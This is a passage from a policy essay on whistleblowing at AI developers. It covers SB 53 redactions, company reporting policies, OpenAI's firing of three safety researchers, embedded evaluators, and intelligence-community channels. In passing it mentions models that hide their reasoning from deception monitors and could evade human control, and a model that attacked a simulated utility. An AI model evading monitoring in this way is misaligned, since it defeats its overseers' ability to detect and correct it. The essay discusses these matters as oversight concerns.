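The technical methods would first establish which model a developer had trained or used, so that inspectors could test the right one. Ideally, the inspectors would learn the result and very little else. The tester could then prove that the model exceeded the limit without anyone outside the company seeing its weights or the attack steps.

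Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. They consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but think the programs' effectiveness depends on how many people are hiding a violation and how loyal those people are. They favor "narrowly scoped, non-public" whistleblowing, which is closer to the tester's message to the attorney general than to her public statement.

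Even perfect verification could prove only that a model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, not that 2 was a safe limit. At a 20% success rate, someone who could try ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An employee who thinks the limit is too high, or the test too easy, still has to explain the test to someone.

### Redactions and confidential summaries under SB 53

SB 53 is meant to separate what the public should know from what only the state should know. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights, and its report on a new model must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

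The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Disclosures about models used only inside the company are more private. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The office must provide a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff who need to know. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain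 them by filing a request.

These rules are a reasonable compromise, but a developer could use them to hide a danger. Suppose the company in the example releases the model and publishes a report on it. An honest redaction would read: "The model succeeded in 7 of 10 runs of a cyberattack test. We have removed the prompts to protect public safety." A company with something to hide might write: "We have removed our cyberattack results to protect trade secrets." Readers of the second version can't tell whether the company removed a valuable method or an embarrassing score.

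The summaries for the state have a similar weakness. The company writes them, so it can describe the failed test as a "mixed result" and leave out the number. If it never assessed a particular risk, it has nothing to summarize. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining transparency with ways to verify safety claims independently, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to routinely compare a redacted document with the original.

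An employee may be the only person who can compare the redacted document with the original and is willing to report the result. Excessive redaction gives her better legal grounds to disclose what was removed, because SB 53 allows only necessary redactions and she can argue that one made to avoid embarrassment violates the act. A summary that misrepresents the risk may also violate the act's ban on false statements. In either case, she could report a suspected violation to the attorney general in confidence, and the federal immunity would cover her disclosure of the redacted passage. Because the developer must keep the unredacted version for five years, she could also identify the passage by page and let the state demand the original.

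### Whether an employee can judge alone

An employee often knows more about a particular danger than her managers do, but she needs other kinds of knowledge to decide what is safe to reveal. A tester who knows how a model attacked a simulated utility may not know whether real utilities have the same weakness, whether a competitor has already published the method, or whether criminals are stuck on the step she is about to describe.

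Relying on individual judgment becomes riskier as more people know a secret, because one person can reveal it even if everyone else is careful. Suppose 100 employees know how to reproduce a dangerous result, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them publishes it.

This is a strong argument against letting each employee decide whether to publish prompts or the location of a security flaw. It is a much weaker argument against letting them say that a model exceeded its limit, because a false claim would embarrass the company but wouldn't give anyone the means to cause harm. Managers aren't neutral judges either, since they may lose money from a delay, and they can keep a hundred people quiet with a single policy.

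An employee can reduce the risk of a mistake by asking a colleague who already has access to the information to challenge her draft and asking her lawyer which details the recipient needs. If they disagree about whether a detail is dangerous, she should leave it out and tell the recipient she has done so, since an official can ask for it later.

She still can't tell from this what her employer will consider confidential. Aschenbrenner edited his document before he shared it, but OpenAI still called it a leak. Thezvi reports that the three fired safety researchers asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

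## Company reporting channels and outside safety evaluators

Developers can spare employees some of this guesswork by telling them in advance where they may take a concern and what they may reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that does part of this, and California's SB 53 now requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. In autumn 2026, these measures did little to help three OpenAI safety researchers, whom the company fired after investigating their contact with an outside researcher.

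### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to let covered employees report concerns to it anonymously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Employees can report the same dangers and violations that the act lets them report outside the company, and they need only a good-faith belief. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. Illinois's frontier safety law has a similar requirement. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), California developers must also tell their officers and directors about whistleblowing activity every quarter and notify employees of their rights.

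SB 53 forbids retaliation only if the employee has reasonable cause for her belief. If a court might find her fears exaggerated, staying anonymous may protect her better than the statute would.

An employee who reports a concern internally can usually include test methods and scores without risking a trade secret claim, because the information stays with its owner. But developers also restrict information internally, so an employee can still get into trouble for reporting to the wrong colleague. OpenAI gave Leopold Aschenbrenner a warning for sending a security memo to members of its board.

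### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. A separate, unpublished policy covers violations of law and other company rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the version released in December 2025. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP.

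| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Internal recipients | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and the security investigations team for misconduct; ordinary work discussions, Compliance or an anonymous line for AI safety | The officer responsible for the RSP, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer (December 2025 version) |
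| Anonymity | A reporting line through which Compliance can answer without learning who the reporter is | A reporting system run by an outside firm, NAVEX |
| Reports to authorities | Allowed without notice to the company, including reports to Congress | Full marks from the Future of Life Institute for explaining the right to report outside |
| Public statements | Protection mentioned only for the European Union, in limited circumstances | No protection found by the Future of Life Institute |

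OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is much broader than those in most of the statutes because it doesn't require a violation of any law or policy. However, OpenAI handles reports of violations differently from reports of other dangers. It may open an investigation into alleged misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its safety policies. For other safety concerns, Compliance only checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can send the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

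Suppose senior managers know that a model failed a test for cyberattacks, understand the result and decide to release the model anyway. No law or company policy forbids the release. If a tester complains, Compliance could correctly close the review after finding that the right people had made an informed decision, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the release was safe. Internal reporting is more useful when the decision-makers haven't seen the result.

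OpenAI also tells its staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", meaning Congress or another government body that enforces laws or may lawfully receive reports. The main text of the policy does not mention trade secrets. If an engineer thought a secret training method was dangerous but lawful and disclosed it to the California attorney general for that reason, she could argue that OpenAI had consented to the disclosure. OpenAI could reply that it had allowed her to report the danger but not to reveal the method. The federal immunity wouldn't settle the dispute, because she didn't suspect a violation of the law. OpenAI could settle it by adding one sentence to the policy that allows staff to include any confidential information reasonably needed for a confidential report to an authority.

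The other seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's index publish no comparable policy. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that describe some channels, and Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk. AIWI asked companies to publish their policies in a 2025 campaign. Its founder told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

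### What the assessments measured

The Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies of nine developers on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive and added four about AI safety. It used evidence through June 3, 2026.

| Developer | What outsiders can read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP | 5.7 |
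| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement about employee protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A brief statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. An item with no available evidence scored 0, so a low average may show only that a company disclosed little. Google's high score rests on its own survey answers, which outsiders can't compare with an actual policy. Some individual scores are also doubtful. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes this. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it claimed to do so in the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing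 policies* (2025).

In the same survey, xAI said its policy covered violations of law, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said theirs also covered credible safety concerns that might violate no policy. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Anthropic said none of its agreements contained clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. That is hard to take literally, since any company with secrets needs some confidentiality clause, and the institute gave Anthropic a score of 0 in 2026 for protecting disclosures to the media.

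None of the 29 items covers whether an employee may include a trade secret in a report. The scores also cannot show how a company behaves when someone criticizes it. Meta got full marks for its ban on retaliation, but it also obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

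AIWI examined OpenAI's policy in more depth and sent the company 13 recommendations about the three-page 2024 version. It judged that the 13-page version of January 2026 at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI can't take credit for all of the changes. The most useful changes are a deadline of two business days to acknowledge a misconduct report, an update within 30 days, and a possible check for retaliation after an investigation closes. Compliance also took over much of the role of the legal department, which has a duty to protect the company rather than the whistleblower.

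AIWI still found important gaps. In the policy, OpenAI doesn't commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, offer an appeal, or explain how independent Compliance is from executives. AIWI assessed only the document, so OpenAI might do some of these things in practice. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. Most American technology companies employ people *at will*, which means they can dismiss employees without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it.

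AIWI therefore advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of the whistleblowers in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95% of those in retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, but they probably aren't comparable, because the first group includes only successful cases. Some difference is still likely, since a company can't easily punish an employee for a complaint it doesn't know about. Reporting only internally can also leave an employee without one legal protection, because the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they never went to the SEC.

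There is much less evidence about what employees think. AIWI claims that many don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. *Call on AI Companies*, a post for its campaign, refers to interviews with current and former insiders, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization may well be more distrustful than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to run an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the nine developers cite no such survey.

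### The investigation at OpenAI

The fullest account of OpenAI's firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The dispute grew out of a technical question about monitoring models for signs of deception by reading the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author.

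In summer 2026, AI company employees discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

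Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. It put Korbak on the team working with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyze the logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected the three researchers of passing information about its model architectures to an outside safety researcher.

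OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

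### What each side says

OpenAI said on October 9 that the three employees it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement reported by KJZZ, it added that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

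The three say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each describes a somewhat different reason:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much with outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and shared the contents with nobody.

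Balesni and Korbak also say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. OpenAI replied that it hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that Signal wasn't the only reason. In Wang's case, it said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

All three told The Wall Street Journal that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. This denial is broader than Balesni's earlier statement about intellectual property, and it contradicts OpenAI's accusation more directly if the accusation is about leaks. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters, but this doesn't establish what the researchers told him.

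In an open letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its commitment to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and others working on safety. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The letter doesn't settle the dispute about the firings, because a company can support these requests and still fire someone for breaking its rules.

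A company in OpenAI's position has some reason to say little publicly, since a detailed accusation might confirm that the leaked information was accurate and could harm three people's careers. But if the researchers' account is right, these reasons don't explain why OpenAI couldn't give them the details in private. Without the messages or OpenAI's investigation file, an outsider can't tell whether the company punished a serious leak or used a minor breach as a pretext.

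The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on which account is true. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise safety concerns. The claim is secondhand, and Korbak has an interest in the dispute, but it is plausible because those colleagues also don't know which conduct would get them fired.

### The law on messages to an outside researcher

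Greenblatt is not a government official, and no one has suggested that he is the researchers' lawyer. The federal immunity therefore wouldn't cover a trade secret the researchers disclosed to him, even if they suspected a violation of law. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include outside researchers either. OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside authorities, but Redwood and METR are not authorities.

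The researchers' best defense to a trade secret claim would be that they disclosed no secret, or that OpenAI had consented. Permission to speak with Greenblatt is evidence of consent, but how much it helps depends on its terms. Permission to discuss a proposal about monitoring would cover the arguments in the proposal, but it wouldn't obviously cover a remark that the next model already uses the design the proposal warns against.

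OpenAI's policy lists the unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct. An employee could break that rule by sending an authorized person a message through an unapproved channel, even if the message contains no secrets. She wouldn't be liable for misappropriation, but an at-will employer could fire her for it unless some law protected her.

Disappearing messages can hurt both the employee and the employer. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they leave less for a thief to find. But evidence that would clear an innocent employee can disappear with them, and a suspicious employer may assume the worst about what is missing. An employee who has permission to talk to an outsider should ask for that permission in writing, including which subjects it covers and which app she may use. If the company wants records, she should use a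 channel that keeps them.

The researchers might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. SB 53 also protects covered employees who tell a superior about a catastrophic danger. Balesni could argue that his discussion with a senior executive qualifies, because a model that people can't monitor might evade their control. OpenAI could reply that he was proposing an industry-wide policy, not reporting a danger from the company's own activities.

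If a court agreed with Balesni and found that his report had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would bear SB 53's heavy burden of proving that it would have fired him anyway. The deleted messages could then weaken OpenAI's case, because it would need to prove what he had done wrong without being able to read them. It might still succeed by relying on the surviving messages and its rules about communication channels.

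### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside safety researcher whom a developer gives access inside the company, with conditions on what she may publish. Employees can show technical evidence to this independent expert without misappropriating trade secrets, as long as they stay within the agreed terms, because the developer has consented to the disclosure.

The Wall Street Journal reports that in October 2026, Anthropic announced it would give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI then disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some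 of the findings it could share.

Both arrangements go further than ordinary outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute earlier in the year that outsiders who test an unreleased model sign nondisclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish the results. They may publish freely about tests they run on their own after the release. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews their work, and it may remove passages, while Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries. OpenAI also said that many teams inside the company were using its latest model before outsiders finished testing it. An evaluator who works in the company's offices could notice a danger before a model is used that widely.

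Anthropic's instruction also gives employees a clearer rule than case-by-case permission does, because they may share anything that isn't on a list. But the categories on the list may be vague. Suppose an Anthropic engineer wants to tell METR that people won't be able to read the next model's reasoning. She could mean this as a description of the risk, but a manager might call it a disclosure about the architecture. The company should tell her which it is before she speaks, and shouldn't punish an honest mistake if its rule was unclear.

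Embedded evaluators could make some of the riskiest disclosures by employees unnecessary. For example, if METR's researchers can open the evaluation report themselves, the tester whose model took over a simulated water utility doesn't have to copy it. The researchers can also judge whether the simulation was realistic and repeat the test, which a state official might be unable to do. The company's secrets stay on its own systems.

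But the evaluators may not be able to warn anyone else. They owe the developer a duty of confidence, much as employees do, and if the company may redact the score, the public could learn little more than that the evaluators ran "a cybersecurity test." It would help if evaluators had the right to say publicly whether redactions changed the report's conclusions. METR did this after an earlier review by OpenAI, writing that the company's comments had not led it to change its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result.

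An evaluator has the same federal immunity as an employee, and it likewise doesn't cover her if she reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53's retaliation rules don't cover her, because she doesn't work for the developer, and the developer could end her access. OpenAI says that METR has no financial ties to it apart from free use of its models for testing. But METR still depends on developers for access, which could make it cautious about criticizing them.

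Outside evaluators are also few. METR decided not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. A few evaluators can't read every internal discussion at a large developer, so they need employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for METR's investigation, and by his account it fired him over how he communicated with METR. If other employees conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous, evaluators will learn less, even if they have access to many of the company's systems.

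The exclusion of architectures is the hardest limit to get around. Developers have good commercial reasons for it, and an evaluator can often manage without the design. She can still test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, but only after the company has trained it. Balesni and his colleagues worried about designs that companies might choose in the future, and an employee who sees a plan for such a design may be the only person able to warn about it in time. Under terms like Anthropic's, the employee can take the plan to her managers or the board, but she can't show it to METR without special permission.

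## National-security whistleblowing channels as a model

American intelligence employees face a harsher version of the same problem, because showing classified evidence to the wrong person can be a crime. In 1998, Congress gave them a way to bring such evidence to a few lawmakers who may lawfully see it. The procedure has deadlines, investigators and secure places to keep the evidence. Employees of American AI developers lack most of these. But the procedure has sometimes worked badly, particularly when the complaint concerned someone powerful.

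### Reporting an urgent concern

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside the government. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community works within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates 18 agencies. An employee of one of those agencies, or of a contractor, can go through him to reach Congress if she has an *urgent concern*. Section 3033(k)(5) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, defines this as any of the following:

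- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy
- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or willfully withholding such a fact from Congress
- retaliation for reporting an urgent concern

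The first item doesn't require a violation of law, so it is broader than most of the laws that protect AI employees. If a similar rule covered AI developers, a tester could report that her company's weapons test misses dangerous answers, because that is a deficiency. She would have more trouble reporting that managers had knowingly accepted a risk, since they could call that a difference of opinion.

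The procedure has four steps:

1. The employee gives the inspector general a written complaint. If she can't submit one in writing, he makes a record of what she tells him.
2. She confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. He sends the complaint and his finding to the Director, who has 7 calendar days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
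4. If he doesn't find the complaint credible, or doesn't pass it on accurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the Director through him, then obtain and follow the Director's security instructions.

Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from when the inspector general received the complaint. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives this older rule. An employee who relies on it could be waiting for the 14 days to end when they haven't yet begun.

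The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days. The employee may tell committee members that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it. No court can review how the inspector general or the Director handles the complaint, and the Director has no deadline for giving the security instructions in the fourth step.

### Retaliation and nondisclosure agreements

Section 3033 forbids officials from punishing an employee for complaining to the inspector general, unless she knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. 50 U.S.C. § 3234 also covers reports to agency heads and the intelligence committees, and since 2018 it has protected contractors' employees. It protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. Another statute forbids agencies from revoking a security clearance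 in retaliation, since an employee who loses her clearance usually loses her job.

These protections are weaker than they look, because section 3234 leaves enforcement to the President and gives the employee no clear right to sue. An inspector general investigates her complaint, and a panel of three inspectors general can review the result. SB 53, by contrast, lets a covered employee sue her employer.

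Government nondisclosure agreements protect whistleblowers better than most private ones do. Under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, they must state that they don't override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report violations to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. Agreements for contractors on intelligence work can be narrower, but they must still make clear that they allow disclosures to Congress and authorized officials that are essential to reporting a substantial violation of law. Lawmakers could easily require AI developers' agreements to include a similar statement, which would cover more than the notice that the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires.

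### Prepublication review

Former intelligence officers must usually submit their drafts to their old agency before publishing, so that it can remove classified information. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over his profits, because he had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval.

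The Court decided the case without oral argument. Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, compared Snepp's promise to a noncompete agreement, which courts enforce only to the extent that it is reasonable. He thought the CIA had no legitimate interest in delaying or censoring unclassified material. A California judge might sympathize with that comparison, given how the court in *Brown v. TGS Management* treated an overbroad confidentiality agreement.

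In 1972, a federal appeals court said the CIA should respond to a manuscript within 30 days, but authors have often waited much longer. Five former officials sued over the system in 2019, arguing that its vague standards and long delays violated the First Amendment. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited months for the review of his book about the interrogation of detainees, and the government then demanded more than 100 deletions. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), an appeals court ruled against the officials, relying heavily on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The House Intelligence Committee's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2024 included a section on a common review policy for all the intelligence agencies.

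Officials can also use prepublication review for political purposes. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, wrote a book critical of President Trump. The career official who reviewed it concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information, but a political appointee then began a second review. The government sued to stop publication, but a judge refused to block the book because copies had already spread widely.

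Prepublication review could still help former AI researchers, who often have to guess what their old employers consider secret. Suppose a developer agreed to let an independent reviewer read a former employee's essay within 30 days and remove any trade secrets, and promised not to sue over the rest. The researcher would get a reliable answer before publishing. The review should be voluntary, so that a researcher who skips it is no worse off than she is now. If it were compulsory, as it was for Snepp, a company could punish her for skipping it even if her essay revealed no secrets.

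### The complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director. The Director's office asked the Justice Department for advice instead of forwarding the complaint within seven days.

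The Justice Department advised in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the complaint did not have to go to Congress, because a president's call with a foreign leader isn't an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. It added that officials could still report possible crimes to the attorney general. Its reading of the statute was plausible, but it meant that officials who answered to the president could keep a complaint about him from Congress.

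Congress received the complaint in late September anyway, after Atkinson told the committees that it existed, without revealing its contents, and they demanded it. The channel therefore delivered the information only after political pressure. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate later acquitted him.

The dispute left open which official had the final say on what counts as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide. It also removed the requirement that the reported activity be under the Director's authority. A president's diplomatic call might still not count as an intelligence activity, but the Justice Department could no longer overrule an inspector general who thought it did.

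The two people most responsible for using the channel have suffered for it. Trump fired Atkinson in 2020. In April 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, asked the Justice Department to investigate both Atkinson and the whistleblower, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. She accused Atkinson of relying on secondhand evidence, but her office didn't specify any crimes, and the documents she released contained no direct evidence of any. *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment* (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026) reports that government transparency advocates have long warned such referrals could deter future whistleblowers.

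### The eight-month delay

The fourth step's lack of a deadline caused trouble in 2025. On May 21, an intelligence employee complained that distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The employee's lawyer said Gabbard had bypassed the normal distribution of an intercepted call and taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

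The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second. The employee could therefore go directly to the committees, but only after receiving security instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint. The inspector general's office asked for these instructions at least monthly, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026).

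CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* lists the official reasons for the delay, including complicated classification, a 43-day government shutdown and leadership changes. The White House also reviewed the complaint for executive privilege. Gabbard said in December that nobody had told her her approval was pending. She gave the instructions on January 30, 2026, 254 days after the employee filed the complaint. When the lawyer then offered to brief lawmakers himself, her general counsel warned that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

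The complaint may have been weak. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, said he would probably not have considered it urgent, and the Republican chair of the House committee said it wasn't credible. But Fox had been an aide to Gabbard, and Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, said his copy was too heavily redacted to judge. The committees need to see even a weak complaint in time to judge it for themselves.

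Congress could require the Director of National Intelligence to give the instructions within seven days and let the inspector general give them if she doesn't. The existing rule on conflicts of interest wouldn't have helped, because it would have sent a complaint about the Director back to her. Under section 416 of title 5, in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, an agency head who decides they have a conflict returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director instead.

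### Thomas Drake and the official figures

Thomas Drake was a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His former lawyer says in Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard’s conflict of interest* (2026) that he was one of the earliest whistleblowers to use the 1998 act. He gave evidence to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive NSA surveillance program. The inspector general's 2004 report criticized the NSA's use of resources, but most of it stayed secret and Drake thought too little had changed. He then contacted a newspaper reporter, though he said he gave her nothing classified.

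In 2010, prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies. The Espionage Act counts concerned documents he had allegedly kept, not his conversations with the reporter. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges shortly before trial in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. That plea might not be possible today if he was entitled to open the files, because the Supreme Court later narrowed the computer crime statute in *Van Buren*. Drake avoided prison but lost his career. Using the official channel didn't protect his later contact with the press, and it gave him no way to make the agency act on the investigators' findings.

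Published figures on these channels are old and incomplete. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations. The complaints covered all kinds of subjects, so the figures don't show how often the offices ignored a serious danger. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unpublished official review of 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies. The agencies had sided with the employee in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were presumably unfounded, but a success rate of about 0.5% would discourage most people from relying on the protection against reprisal.

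### What AI developers could copy

| Feature | Intelligence agencies | American AI developers | Could lawmakers copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared recipients | Inspectors general and the intelligence committees | Government officials and lawyers, with no vetting for AI secrets | Yes, by designating and vetting an office |
| Secure storage | Classified networks and safes | The company's own systems; an agency's may be less secure | Yes, at some cost |
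| Authority over what is secret | Government officials, under public rules | The company, until a court disagrees | Only in part |
| Independent investigators | Inspectors general with access to staff and records | Company staff, or evaluators the company has invited | Yes, with power to demand records |
| Deadlines | 14 days, then 7 | Monthly updates on internal reports under SB 53 | Yes, including a deadline for every step |

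The hardest feature to copy is the set of rules on what may be kept secret. Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or avoid embarrassment. Officials sometimes do so anyway, but an employee can at least cite the rule, which has no equivalent in a company's confidentiality agreement.

The government can permit its employees to disclose its secrets, and a report to an inspector general keeps the information inside the government. The closest equivalent for an AI developer's employee is a report to the company's board, since a report to a government official discloses the company's secret to an outsider. Congress can override the company's objection, but it must do so expressly, as it did for suspected violations of law in the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

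The company's ownership of a secret also limits what an office may do with it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so an agency that promised a developer confidentiality and then published its training method might owe the developer compensation. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization can also go to prison for up to a year. These rules should make developers more willing to accept such an office, but would also make it harder for the office to warn the public in detail.

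### Proposals for an AI whistleblower office

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a central office that would receive and investigate reports from the whole industry and reward people who make them. Their proposal is more detailed than the Institute for Law & AI's proposal for a federal hotline, and they concentrate on how to persuade employees to come forward.

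Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 items per case. Where evidence was missing, they gave a range.

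Their main findings were:

- At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least 33% also had a grudge.
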